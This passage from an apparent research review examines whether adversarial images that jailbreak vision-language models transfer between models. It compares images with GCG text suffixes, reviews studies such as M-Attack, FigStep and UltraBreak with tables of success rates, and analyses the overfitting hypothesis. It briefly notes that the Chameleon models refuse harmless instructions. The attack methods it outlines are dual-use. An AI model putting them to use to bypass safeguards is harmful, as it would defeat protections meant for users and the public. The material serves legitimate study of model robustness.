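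The Chameleon-30B results are less informative. The model refused 98.8% of the plain requests, and the best suffix broke only five of 80. Rando and colleagues describe the Chameleon models as overly cautious because they often refuse harmless instructions too. An image would have had to be very effective to succeed at all. It is still notable that no image broke even one request on a model from the same family.

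The tokenizer shortcut could explain part of the failure, since images made with one version of it stopped working when processed by the real tokenizer, even on Chameleon-7B. Images made with the other version kept much of their effect on that model with the real tokenizer, but transferred no better.

Rando and colleagues also optimized images for a single request and tested them on that same request. These images transferred no better than the universal ones, with the same success rates of zero and 10.0% on the two targets. This result counts against the explanation that images fail on other models because they have to work for every request.

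### The dispute over an earlier success

Earlier results on whether image attacks transfer were mixed. Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed 18 papers, without claiming the list was complete. By their reading, four reported transfer, two had partial or mixed results, four found none, and eight did not report on it. Three of the four papers that reported transfer included attacks that made a model misdescribe an image or produce a chosen output. The fourth covered only jailbreaks, and its result contradicts that of Schaeffer and colleagues.

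In *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024) claimed strong transfer between open VLMs. They optimized two images, each in a separate run, on three versions of MiniGPT-4, two with Vicuna backbones and one with Llama 2. They used 25 requests for the optimization and tested the images on 100 others, with four different VLMs as targets.

Three kinds of reply counted as successes: direct harmful answers, replies that partly answer the request and partly describe the picture, and replies that merely repeat or reword the request and add little information. The table shows the percentages for direct answers and for all successes separately.

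| Target | One image (average of the two) | Either image, all successes | Either image, direct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 42 | 59 | 59 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 30 | 59 | 25 |
| InstructBLIP | 19 | 33 | 6 |
| LLaVA | 21 | 28 | 28 |

The paper's headline figures are in the middle column. As with the ensemble figures for suffixes, a request counts as broken if any attempt succeeds. For two of the four targets, most of the successes are not direct answers. On InstructBLIP, five in six of the replies counted as successes either mixed in a description of the picture or did little more than repeat the request.

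Schaeffer and colleagues offer several conjectures about why the two studies disagree, but admit that they are not sure. Some of their objections are hard to settle from the published papers, including the charge that Niu and colleagues used phrase matching. Niu and colleagues describe a stricter rule, which counts irrelevant replies as failures. In the same appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues complain that some papers in the field misreport their methods and that this can be seen only in their code. They do not name Niu and colleagues there, but a mismatch between paper and code would explain the conflicting accounts.

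The accounts also conflict over the starting picture. Schaeffer and colleagues say that Niu and colleagues started with a harmful image, such as a picture of a grenade, and made a request about a related subject, so a model that simply described the image might appear to comply. Niu and colleagues, however, say that they start from a uniform grey image when the search may change the picture freely, and that their transfer test follows this set-up. They used harmful pictures in a separate experiment, where the finished image had to stay close to a given one. Unless the code differs from the description here too, this objection does little to weaken the transfer results.

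The missing baseline is a more serious problem, and it doesn't depend on anybody's code. Niu and colleagues do not report how often any of the four targets complied without an attack. In their tests, a single image scored 24% or 25% on LLaVA, depending on the surrogates. Schaeffer and colleagues found a baseline of about 25% on their own VLMs, which include a version of LLaVA-1.5. If the original LLaVA had a similar baseline, the image may have had no effect. The rerun in which LLaVA gave almost the same harmful answer without any picture also suggests this, but it covers only one prompt.

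The missing baselines also weaken the paper's claim that more surrogates improve transfer. Adding the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4 raised the success rate of a single image from 49% to 55% on mPLUG-Owl2, from 34% to 41% on MiniGPT-v2, and by one point on each of the other two targets. Schaeffer and colleagues see larger changes from random sampling alone. The two images also seem to have differed a lot. On mPLUG-Owl2, the single image scored 55% while the average of two was 42%, so if the single image was one of the pair, the other scored 29%.

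The remaining result is the 59% of direct answers on mPLUG-Owl2. This is well above any baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues report for their own models, so it could be real transfer, but it could also mean that mPLUG-Owl2 seldom refuses. Running the same 100 requests with an ordinary photograph would help considerably in telling which explanation is right, but neither team reports having done this.

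### Suffixes on the same kind of VLM

The negative result has another possible weakness. Schaeffer and colleagues compared their images on open VLMs with suffixes on chatbots. The VLMs might have differed so much from one another that no attack would transfer between them, in which case the failure would not be specific to images.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) provide the best control for this in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They ran GCG on VLMs from the Prismatic suite, where image jailbreaks had failed to transfer. Two of the five researchers had also worked on the image study, so the studies use closely related methods but are not independent.

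The researchers used 16 VLMs with several encoders and with backbones from families including Gemma, Mistral and Llama. In each search, they used 25 AdvBench requests to produce one suffix on two surrogate models, then tested it on the other 14 models with new requests. They repeated this for eight surrogate pairs. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated from 1 to 5 the extent to which each reply was both harmful and helpful, and the researchers subtracted each target's rating without the suffix from its rating with it.

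Every text suffix transferred to at least some of the other VLMs. A single suffix's success ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the target, and on the most vulnerable targets it worked about as well as on the surrogates. Gupta and colleagues call these figures success rates, but they define the measure as an average change in rating. Under either interpretation, the suffixes transferred much better than the images. Suffixes still failed on some of these models, so the control shows that they can transfer within the suite, but not that they do so reliably.

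The experiment supports only limited conclusions because the researchers gave the VLMs no picture. Without one, an adapter VLM works as an ordinary language model, since its encoder and projector have nothing to process. It is therefore not surprising that a suffix transferred no better between models with the same kind of encoder. The experiment also did not test whether the suffixes would still work with a photograph in the prompt, which would add several hundred vectors to the model's input.

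Transfer also seemed stronger when the surrogate and target had backbones from the same family. The 16 models came from only a few families, so many of the 14 targets were probably related to the surrogates, in some cases being the same chat model with somewhat different visual training. Shared families may therefore explain part of the result, as with the prompt injections on Qwen models. This makes the suffixes look less impressive as a general attack. But images failed to transfer even between VLMs with the same backbone, so the two kinds of attack differ most clearly among closely related models.

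VLMs of this kind may also refuse only weakly. Gupta and colleagues chose models whose backbones had safety training, but they note that building the VLM may have undone some of it. The high rates here therefore don't predict the rates for a well-defended product. But the images had the same advantage. Any transfer should be visible on a target that complies easily, and the images still had no detectable effect on most of these VLMs.

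Images do seem to transfer worse than suffixes between open VLMs, although the two Prismatic studies used different judges and the image study included many more models. Nobody has yet tested images and suffixes on the same Prismatic VLMs with the same requests and judge, as Rando and colleagues did on a smaller scale with Chameleon and LLaVA. But a difference between judges could hardly explain the gap between no visible effect and complete success, and the Chameleon experiment had the same outcome.

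### Closed models

There is much less evidence for closed models, where suffix attacks became well known. Schaeffer, Rando, Niu, Gupta and their colleagues tested images or suffixes only on open VLMs. None of them repeated the 2023 suffix experiment with an image, which would have meant optimizing the image on open models and sending it to the leading commercial chatbots of the day. The usual comparison is therefore between suffixes on closed chatbots and images on open VLMs.

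This mismatch probably favors the images, because open VLMs tend to have weaker refusals and an attacker can choose surrogates that share components with them. An image that fails under those conditions seems unlikely to succeed on a closed model whose encoder, backbone and training are all unknown. This is only a plausibility argument, though, and a closed model is not always the harder target. Suffixes worked better on GPT-3.5 than on several small open models with strong refusal training.

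A few researchers did include closed systems. In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested attacks on open VLMs and on GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures. Their study is one of four papers listed in the survey by Schaeffer and colleagues that found no transfer. Chen and colleagues also confirmed that image attacks from two earlier papers transferred poorly.

Cui, Li and colleagues made the main claim to the contrary in February 2026, in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. They accept that earlier image jailbreaks transferred poorly and describe an image that is both universal and transferable as an open challenge, but report finding such images with a single surrogate. Their targets include three closed models (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) and six open VLMs.

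Cui and colleagues claim that the new images succeed much more often on average than earlier gradient-based ones on models outside the search. The earlier images hardly transferred, so this is a low bar, and an average can hide large differences between targets. Three of the six open VLMs are also successive generations of Qwen. They argue that these count as different models because they had separate training pipelines. That is a fair point, since images failed to transfer between much more closely related models in the Prismatic suite, but transfer from one Qwen generation to the next would still be weaker evidence than transfer to Claude or Gemini.

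The three closed models are small, inexpensive members of their model families, and Claude 3 Haiku was almost two years old when the study appeared. Success on them would refute the claim that image jailbreaks can never transfer to a closed model. To match the suffixes' record, the images would also have to work on larger models, and clearly more often than an ordinary picture sent with the same words.

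## Which adversarial images do transfer to closed models?

Adversarial images transferred between models long before anyone tried them on chatbots. The first ones targeted image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of categories. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that pixel changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier choose the wrong category. Many of the altered pictures also fooled classifiers that had a different design or different training pictures and weren't used to find the changes.

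Whether an adversarial image transfers depends partly on whether the attacker wants any mistake or a particular one. In 2016, Liu, Chen and colleagues reported in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that images altered to cause any error transferred easily between large classifiers, but images altered to produce one chosen label almost never produced that label on another classifier. When they optimized images on several classifiers at once, a large share did produce the chosen label on another. A jailbreak also needs a particular outcome, since a model that answers with nonsense hasn't complied. But Schaeffer and colleagues found no similar improvement in transfer to ordinary targets when they optimized image jailbreaks on eight surrogates instead of one, although the classifier results suggest there would be one.

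### Images that change what a model sees

A content-altering image looks to a person like one picture, while a VLM describes another. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced an attack of this kind called M-Attack. Its surrogates are three public CLIP encoders with no language model attached. The search changes the pixels of a source picture until the encoders' features for it resemble their features for an unrelated goal picture. Write *x* for the source picture, *t* for the goal picture, *δ* for the pixel changes and $f_j$ for the *j*-th of *m* encoders. The search then maximizes

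$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(f_j(x+\delta),\,f_j(t)\big),$$

where the cosine is 1 if two feature vectors point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. No pixel value may change by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.

The researchers had each closed model describe both the altered picture and the goal picture. A language model then rated how similar the two descriptions were, and a rating above 0.3 out of 1 counted as a success. A stricter measure required the description to match all the keywords that people had written for each picture.

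Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, repeated the test on newer models and added an improved attack, M-Attack-V2, which uses four CLIP encoders as surrogates. Both studies used 100 image pairs for their main results, which the table gives as percentages.

| Target | M-Attack, similar description | M-Attack, all keywords | V2, similar description | V2, all keywords |
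|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 13 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78 | 11 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 3 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40 | 6 | 61 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 30 | 97 | 48 |

Chance agreement between descriptions can't explain these figures. An older attack that uses a single CLIP encoder never scored above 3% in either study, so two unrelated descriptions rarely pass the threshold. Anthropic's model was the hardest target in the 2025 comparison, at 29%, and the easiest in 2026, at 85%. The two studies used different judges, but that is very unlikely to explain such a large increase.

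The main criterion is lenient, as the keyword columns suggest. When *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) raised the similarity threshold to 0.8, M-Attack succeeded with 22.4% of images on GPT-4o and 2.1% on GPT-5.4. The paper's own attack reached 54.3% and 17.7%. In many successes under the looser rule, therefore, the model describes only part of the target image correctly and gets the rest wrong.

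The attacks also succeed less often when they can change each pixel less. With a limit of 8 instead of 16 per pixel, M-Attack's success rate was 82% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a limit of 4, it was 26% and 1%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that every attack they tested, including their own, remains weak on the newest OpenAI models at that limit. Schaeffer and colleagues put no such limit on their jailbreak images, which still failed to transfer.

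Using several surrogates helps here, as it did with classifiers. M-Attack's success dropped by 40% without its ensemble. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which uses altered images to get AI agents past price limits, reports a similar pattern with whole VLMs as surrogates. Its images succeeded on GPT-4o 13% and 16% of the time with two surrogates used separately, 41% with both together, and 45% with four.

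The surrogates may closely resemble the targets, but an attacker can't check this because the encoder inside a closed model is hidden. All seven attacks compared in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) use the same small CLIP encoder. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* found that success fell from 82% on a CLIP encoder to 45% and 39% on two non-CLIP encoders, though it treats these figures as only indicative. Some of the transfer may therefore depend on internal geometry that the encoders share, but the lower rates are still well above zero.

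The effect also appears in larger samples and on other recent models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested its attack with 1,000 image pairs per model and reported an average success rate of 66.7% across five closed models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The strongest earlier attack averaged about 45% on the same five models.

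### Why matching features is a different goal from compliance

The search for an image jailbreak optimizes the image through the whole model, from encoder to answer, while M-Attack optimizes it only through the encoder. M-Attack just has to give one picture the features of another, and any VLM that can describe the second picture already has the abilities it needs to describe the first one the same way.

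The goal picture is also an ordinary photograph. Any competent encoder has to distinguish a photograph of a dog from one of a cake, whatever its training data, so separately trained encoders may respond to the same visual details. Li, Zhao and colleagues built their attack on this hypothesis. They observed that earlier failed attacks had spread changes with no recognizable content almost evenly over the picture, and that closed models often described the resulting images as blurry or abstract.

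No everyday picture means "answer the harmful request", so the search for a jailbreak image can't copy the features of one. It has to find a pattern that changes the behavior of a particular language model, and the pattern's effect depends on how that model processes the vectors from its own projector. There is no obvious reason for the pattern to affect other models in the same way. This is a plausible explanation for the difference in transfer, but it doesn't show which part of the chain is responsible.

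Refusal training also doesn't stop content-altering images, because developers don't train models to refuse to describe ordinary objects such as cakes. Extra reasoning doesn't help much either. M-Attack succeeded with 94% of images on OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and the improved version succeeded with 98% on o3, although o3 can inspect images as part of its reasoning. o3 sometimes remarked on suspicious artifacts in the picture but still described the injected content. A high success rate of this kind is therefore evidence about how well a model perceives images, but little evidence of how easily it can be jailbroken.

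### Pictures with readable text or a meaningful scene

Other images, which need no pixel optimization, do get closed models to comply with harmful requests. The best-known example is *FigStep*, first posted in November 2023. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025) turn the prohibited content into a picture of written words, which the model reads. They attribute the attack's success to safety training that covers typed text far better than visual input.

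FigStep does not transfer in the strict sense, because it uses no surrogate model. An attacker can send the same picture to any model that reads text in images, but each request needs its own picture, so the attack is not universal. Cui and colleagues tested FigStep on open VLMs, where it succeeded on 67% of requests on average, compared with 41% for the plain requests. On LLaVA-1.6, however, it did worse than the plain requests (48% against 80%), because that model refused few of the plain requests.

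*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tested FigStep and several new attacks on recent models. The new attacks hide the request in an image so that the model has to work it out. One writes the request in invented symbols and supplies a key, another uses visual riddles whose answers are the missing words, and two others replace a revealing object or word in a scene so that the model must infer it from context. Each image comes with text that asks the model to interpret it and then carry out the task.

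The study's most useful feature is its controls. The researchers also tested a plain-text version of each new attack, which separates the effect of the picture from the effect of the disguise. Three judge models voted on each reply, and only full compliance counted as a success. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded on closed models at least once in up to five attempts.

| Attack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
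|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols, as text | 10.7 | 89.3 | 15.1 | 5.7 |
| Symbols, as image | 40.9 | 97.5 | 14.5 | 8.2 |
| Riddles, as text | 39.6 | 67.9 | – | 24.5 |
| Riddles, as image | 13.8 | 52.2 | 6.3 | 13.2 |
| FigStep | 45.9 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 3.8 |

For symbols, the image version succeeded almost four times as often as the text version on Claude Haiku 4.5, but the two were within about eight points of each other on the other three models. For riddles, text worked better on every model that had both versions. The table better supports a gap between safety training on text and on images in some models for some disguises than the general gap that Azulay and colleagues describe. Some of the failures may also have little to do with safety, since models often misunderstood the pictures, especially the riddles.

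The researchers didn't study transfer, which they list as a limitation. In their tests, images still got several closed models to comply, in one case on nearly every request. Success varies greatly from model to model, as it does for suffixes. For example, FigStep worked on almost half the requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 but on fewer than 4% of those to GPT-5.2.

### Recent claims of transferable image jailbreaks

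Some recent attacks combine a meaningful picture with optimized pixels. In *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) generate a separate picture for each harmful request, related to its content. They then alter the pixels, using a CLIP encoder as surrogate, so that the picture's features move closer to those of various phrasings of the request. With GPT-4 as judge, the images succeeded on 52.3% of requests on GPT-4o, 68.9% on Gemini and 35.7% on Baidu's ERNIE.

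These rates are hard to interpret because the comparison on closed models includes neither the plain request nor the unaltered picture. The requests came from MM-SafetyBench, and open VLMs comply with that benchmark's requests fairly often even without an attack. In tests by Cui and colleagues, its plain requests succeeded 35% of the time on average. FigStep, which uses no pixel optimization, averaged 44.9% on the same three closed models, compared with 52.3% for the new attack.

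Li, Cao and colleagues ran the missing control on MiniGPT-4, an open VLM. The unaltered picture succeeded 45% of the time, the same picture with random noise 46%, and the optimized one 60%. So the optimized pixels added 15 points, and the picture and wording accounted for the rest. When the researchers only matched the image's CLIP features to the request, the success rate was 18.2%, well below the unaltered picture's 45%. This supports the distinction between the two goals, at least on one model, because moving the image closer to a harmful meaning in CLIP's feature space did not make the VLM more compliant.

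UltraBreak, a universal image from Cui and colleagues, is a stronger challenge to the negative results. They used Qwen2-VL-7B as the surrogate and the HarmBench classifier, which has a mixed reputation, as the judge. The attack also adds words to each request, including an instruction on how to begin the reply. The 2023 suffix experiments showed that such an instruction can have an effect of its own, so Cui and colleagues tested the added words without the image on open VLMs. The table gives success rates in percent on AdvBench.

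| Model | Plain request | Added words, no image | Added words and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (surrogate) | 0.4 | 10.2 | 72.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9 | 10.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 35.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4 | 91.2 | 92.9 |

On LLaVA-1.6, the text accounted for nearly all of the attack's success, but the image made a large difference on the other three targets. It added more than 60 points on Qwen-VL-Chat, a larger effect than the best single suffix had on GPT-3.5 in 2023, although Qwen-VL-Chat is an open model and an older member of the surrogate's family. The 28-point effect on GLM-4.1V is better evidence of general transfer because that model comes from a different family. Scores from a second evaluator, which rates how specific and convincing a reply is, also rose on GLM-4.1V and Qwen2.5-VL but stayed low (0.19 and 0.27 out of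 1).

The paper's ablation doesn't test an ordinary photograph with the same words, which would have been the right control. The closest substitute is another image that Cui and colleagues optimized on the same surrogate with fewer restrictions on its pixels. With the same words, it succeeded on 27.7% of requests on Qwen-VL-Chat, 2.3% on Qwen2.5-VL and 9.4% on GLM-4.1V. A strange picture alone therefore doesn't explain the higher rates. They are exceptions to the pattern that Schaeffer and colleagues found, and they extend well beyond the near-identical models on which images had partly worked before.

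The results on closed models are much weaker. Cui and colleagues left the most harmful requests out of these tests, partly so the providers wouldn't block them.

| Closed model | Plain request | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.0 | 38.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5 | 24.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0 | 20.0 |

On the three small models, the average rose from 20% to 32%. The percentages fit a sample of about 50 requests per model, so each gain amounts to five to seven requests. The rate rose on all three models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the paper reports no results for the added words alone on closed models, and the words had a large effect on some open models, so the image may have contributed little to the gain. Two older image jailbreaks in the same comparison averaged 11% and 15%, less than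 the plain requests.

The attack had no visible benefit on the two larger models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied less often than with no attack. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the difference in size between these models and the surrogate. Within the Qwen family, they saw better transfer from larger surrogates and to smaller targets, but they lacked the computing power to test the idea at the scale of the leading closed models.

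The restrictions on UltraBreak's search produced image patterns that look like letters. Cui and colleagues suggest that these patterns transfer because VLMs from different developers all learn to read text in pictures, an ability FigStep also relies on. If they are right, the most transferable optimized jailbreak so far works partly by resembling something many models already recognize, much as content-altering images do.

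Closed models can thus be attacked through images, including images whose pixels an attacker optimized without any access to the target. Images have mostly failed to transfer when they were optimized to draw a compliant answer from the surrogate. Anyone who attributes this failure to the image pathway as a whole, for instance to differences between companies' encoders or to resizing that destroys fine patterns, also has to explain how content-altering images get through the same pathway on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

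## Does an optimized image overfit the model it was made on?

Content-altering images transfer, so optimizing pixels can't by itself prevent transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image jailbreaks may fail to transfer because an image gives the search too much freedom. An optimizer that can adjust hundreds of thousands of pixel values will probably find a pattern that exploits a quirk of the surrogate that other models don't have. A 20-token suffix leaves far fewer options, so a suffix that works at all may have to exploit a weakness that many models share.

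A jailbreak overfits when it depends on quirks of the cases it was optimized on and therefore fails on new ones. It can overfit to requests, models or both. Image jailbreaks usually work on new requests, so if overfitting explains why they transfer poorly, they must be overfitting to models.

### Counting suffixes and images

Schaeffer and colleagues support their suggestion with a count. A vocabulary of *V* tokens allows $V^N$ different suffixes of *N* tokens. Their images have 786,432 adjustable numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible images is

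$$256^{786{,}432} = 10^{786{,}432\,\times\,\log_{10}256} \approx 10^{1{,}894{,}000}.$$

The paper rounds this up to $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$. For suffixes, it assumes a vocabulary of at most 160,000 tokens and rounds the result to $10^{100}$. Vicuna's vocabulary is smaller. Once tokenized, a Chameleon image has more possible values than a suffix but fewer than an ordinary image.

| Input | Adjustable parts | Values per part | Possible inputs |
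|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix, Vicuna's vocabulary | 20 | 32,000 | $10^{90}$ |
| Suffix, vocabulary of 160,000 | 20 | 160,000 | $10^{104}$ |
| Chameleon image as tokens | 1,024 | 8,192 | $10^{4{,}007}$ |
| Image of 512 × 512 pixels | 786,432 | 256 | $10^{1{,}894{,}000}$ |

A larger search space contains more inputs that succeed by luck. Zou and colleagues optimized one of their suffixes on 25 requests and four models, or 100 combinations. Suppose a random string had a 50% chance of succeeding on each combination by luck. About one string in $10^{30}$ would then succeed on all 100, or some $10^{60}$ of the strings that can be made from Vicuna's vocabulary. With a 10% chance, there would probably be none. Schaeffer and colleagues optimized images on as many as 416 AdvBench requests and eight models, or 3,328 combinations. Even with a chance of one in a million on each, about $10^{1{,}874{,}000}$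 images would succeed on all 3,328 by luck.

These odds are invented, and the combinations aren't independent, because an input that breaks one refusal often breaks others. But images would have many accidental solutions under almost any odds, while suffixes would have many only under some.

The number of possible images is only a rough guide to overfitting. Changing one pixel by one step produces a new image but hardly changes what the model receives. Shrinking the picture to 336 × 336 pixels, as LLaVA-1.5 does, reduces the number of possible images by more than a million orders of magnitude, to about $10^{816{,}000}$, but it need not make overfitting any less likely.

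The count also doesn't show which solution the search will reach. The same space contains pictures of readable instructions, some of which get closed models to comply, so it includes jailbreaks that work on more than one model. But a search that starts from noise and follows the surrogate's gradient isn't especially likely to reach them if it can find a quirk of the surrogate sooner.

### Breaking eight models as easily as one

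The best evidence for the hypothesis is that Schaeffer and colleagues could optimize one image to break eight VLMs without the search taking longer or ending at a worse loss than it did for a single model. If few images could break any given model, finding one that breaks all eight should be harder.

The image optimized on eight models did not break a ninth. If it exploited a weakness that the eight share, it should usually have broken the ninth too. An image may instead have room for several separate solutions, one for each model or small group of models. That would fit both how easily the image was found and its failure to transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues compare their result to a 2023 finding by Fort that a single adversarial pattern, added to many different pictures, can make a model assign each picture its own chosen label.

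Adding a second model seems to restrict a text search more. Meade and colleagues optimized suffixes on two Llama 2 models together, but most of these jailbroke neither model. Suffixes optimized on the smaller model alone often worked. The 24-hour limit on each search may explain some of the failures.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that attacking several models at once is unlikely to constrain an image enough on its own. Their experiment with near-identical VLMs limits that conclusion. They again optimized images of the same size on eight models, and the images worked almost perfectly on a ninth, unless the ninth was the two-stage version. So eight models can be enough to constrain 786,432 free numbers if the target closely resembles them. How much that freedom matters depends on how much the models differ. Schaeffer and colleagues never used more than eight surrogates, so it remains unclear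 whether an image optimized on 30 ordinary VLMs would work on a 31st.

### Overfitting in text searches

Suffixes may overfit as well. Zou and colleagues used GCG to optimize a suffix on four models and tested it on closed models throughout the run. In the first half, the loss on those four models fell sharply and transfer improved, but in the second half the loss leveled off and transfer declined. They describe this as a sign of potential overfitting and note that stopping before 500 steps sometimes gave better results. Their main experiments used the suffix with the lowest loss after 500 steps, so some of the 2023 success rates may understate what the method could do.

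This is the pattern overfitting should produce, but it comes from a single run, and GCG runs vary a lot. Schaeffer and colleagues report no similar early peak for images, which failed to transfer even after a much longer search. If images do overfit, they apparently do so before optimization finds anything that works on other models.

Later work on GCG tried to improve transfer by changing the search objective. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guiding not Forcing* that the usual objective is too strict because it rewards the surrogate for producing one exact opening, including details unrelated to compliance. For example, when asked to begin with a numbered step, Llama 3 and Gemma tend to put the step's label in bold after a blank line, while Llama 2 tends to use plain text on the next line. A string that forces an exact format may therefore depend on how one model formats its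 answers.

They added an instruction that tells the model how to begin its reply, and limited the loss to the first few tokens of that beginning. The strings were 100 tokens long and came before the request. The search used 20 HarmBench requests and one surrogate, Llama 3 8B. The tests used HarmBench's standard set of 200 requests. The table gives average success rates over three runs, in percent.

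| Objective | Llama 3 8B (surrogate) | Average of seven targets | Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.5 | 18.4 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| Loss on first tokens only | 25.8 | 14.1 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Instruction added | 51.0 | 44.8 | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Both changes | 85.2 | 50.3 | 21.0 | 13.5 |

Average transfer nearly tripled, but most of the gain came from the instruction. Shortening the loss did not help without the instruction. With Llama 2 7B as the surrogate, shortening the loss made almost no difference even with the instruction (49.9% with the shorter loss and 49.3% without it).

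Yang and colleagues don't report how well the instruction works without an optimized string, and some of the weaker targets may follow the instruction alone. Their best result on GPT-4, 13.5%, is close to the 13.1% that Zou and colleagues got in 2023 with an instruction to begin by agreeing and no suffix. However, the two studies used different requests, judges and versions of GPT-4.

The standard search also did poorly on its own surrogate, scoring 31.5%. An overfitted attack should do well on its surrogate and fail on other models. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from a search that works better everywhere.

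A further test provides better evidence of overfitting. Yang and colleagues kept the instruction and varied how many tokens of the reply's opening the loss covered. As the loss went from covering two tokens to the whole opening, success on Llama 2 7B fell from 21% to 2.5%, while success on the surrogate fell only from 85.2% to 71.8%. Success on Qwen2, which has weaker refusals, stayed at about 87%. Optimizing for the whole opening therefore reduced success proportionally far more on a well-defended target than on the surrogate. The size of this effect is uncertain because the main results give 51.0% on the surrogate for what appears to be the same setting, with large differences between runs.

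In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced one GCG run of 500 steps with ten runs of 30 steps, then continued the four most promising strings for 50 steps each, which kept the total the same. With Llama 2 7B as the surrogate, average success on seven other models rose from 52.5% to 69.7%. Success on the surrogate rose even more, from 43.7% to 78.7%, evidently because the long run had got stuck with a mediocre string. The improvement on other models is therefore not clear further support for shorter runs.

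Much of the gain also came from how Xiao and colleagues chose the final string. Choosing the one with the lowest average loss gave success rates of 57.0% on the targets and 55.0% on the surrogate. They did better with a rule that also considered how many requests had a low loss and gave extra weight to the hardest half. A low average loss was therefore a poor guide to success even on the surrogate. This flaw in the objective can look like overfitting when researchers measure only transfer.

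These results need some caution. The standard deviations in the preprint's appendix table for a second surrogate are placeholders, according to its caption. Every prompt also included an instruction on how to begin the reply, again with no test of the instruction alone.

### Freedom that does no harm

Having many free values doesn't seem to be enough to cause overfitting, because other attacks have them too and still transfer. Adversarial images for classifiers also have continuous pixels, and many of them transfer. M-Attack, which makes closed models misdescribe pictures, produces images that transfer well. It may change each pixel value by up to 16 in either direction, which leaves 33 options per value and about $10^{1{,}194{,}000}$ versions of a 512 × 512 image. Lowering the limit to 8 made the attack less successful on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so less freedom isn't always better.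 This doesn't show that freedom helps transfer, because a tighter limit also weakens the attack itself.

Image jailbreaks also overfit requests less than the count would suggest. Rando and colleagues optimized images on a single request to Chameleon-7B, so the images could easily have worked only on that request. The two images succeeded on 27.5% and 31.3% of new requests, compared with 17.5% for a GCG suffix optimized on one request and 2.5% with no attack. Optimizing on more requests made the images work on a wider range of requests but didn't improve transfer to other models.

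Suffixes can generalize from one request as well. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined more than 1,000 GCG suffixes, each optimized on a single request to Gemma 2. Most of them worked on more than 2% of the harmful requests tested, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%. In both cases the requests go to the same model, so a pattern that disables that model's refusals can work on many requests without working on other models. The search has to include different models to find what they have in common, however many requests it uses.

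Text attacks provide another check, because Xiao and colleagues reran Yang and colleagues' method with 20 tokens instead of 100. Both studies used Llama 2 7B as the surrogate, HarmBench requests and the same judge, and they shared five targets. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Target | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 80.2 | 81.8 |
| Vicuna 7B | 78.5 | 82.3 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 66.3 | 67.0 |
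| Gemma 7B | 13.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.2 | 80.2 |

With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, going from 20 to 100 tokens raises the number of possible strings from about $10^{90}$ to $10^{450}$. The longer strings transferred at least as well to every target. This is not a controlled comparison, because the two teams may have used different search settings and the longer strings also worked better on the surrogate (77.8% against 64.3%). But it provides no evidence that a larger search space makes text attacks transfer worse.

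### Continuity, free values and surrogates

The overfitting hypothesis, as usually stated, combines three possible causes. A continuous search can move in tiny steps and may reach inputs that no discrete search would find. Having many values to adjust gives any search, continuous or not, more room for accidental solutions. And a small set of surrogate models provides too little information to separate general weaknesses from ones specific to those models. Images and suffixes differ in both of the first two, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either.

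Chameleon comes close to isolating the effect of continuity, since its tokenizer turns every image into discrete tokens. During the search, Rando and colleagues replaced the tokenizer with shortcuts. One of these fed the model a blend of tokens at each position, where the real tokenizer picks exactly one, and a temperature setting controlled how evenly the tokens were mixed. The table shows the resulting images' success rates on Chameleon-7B, in percent.

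| Temperature | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
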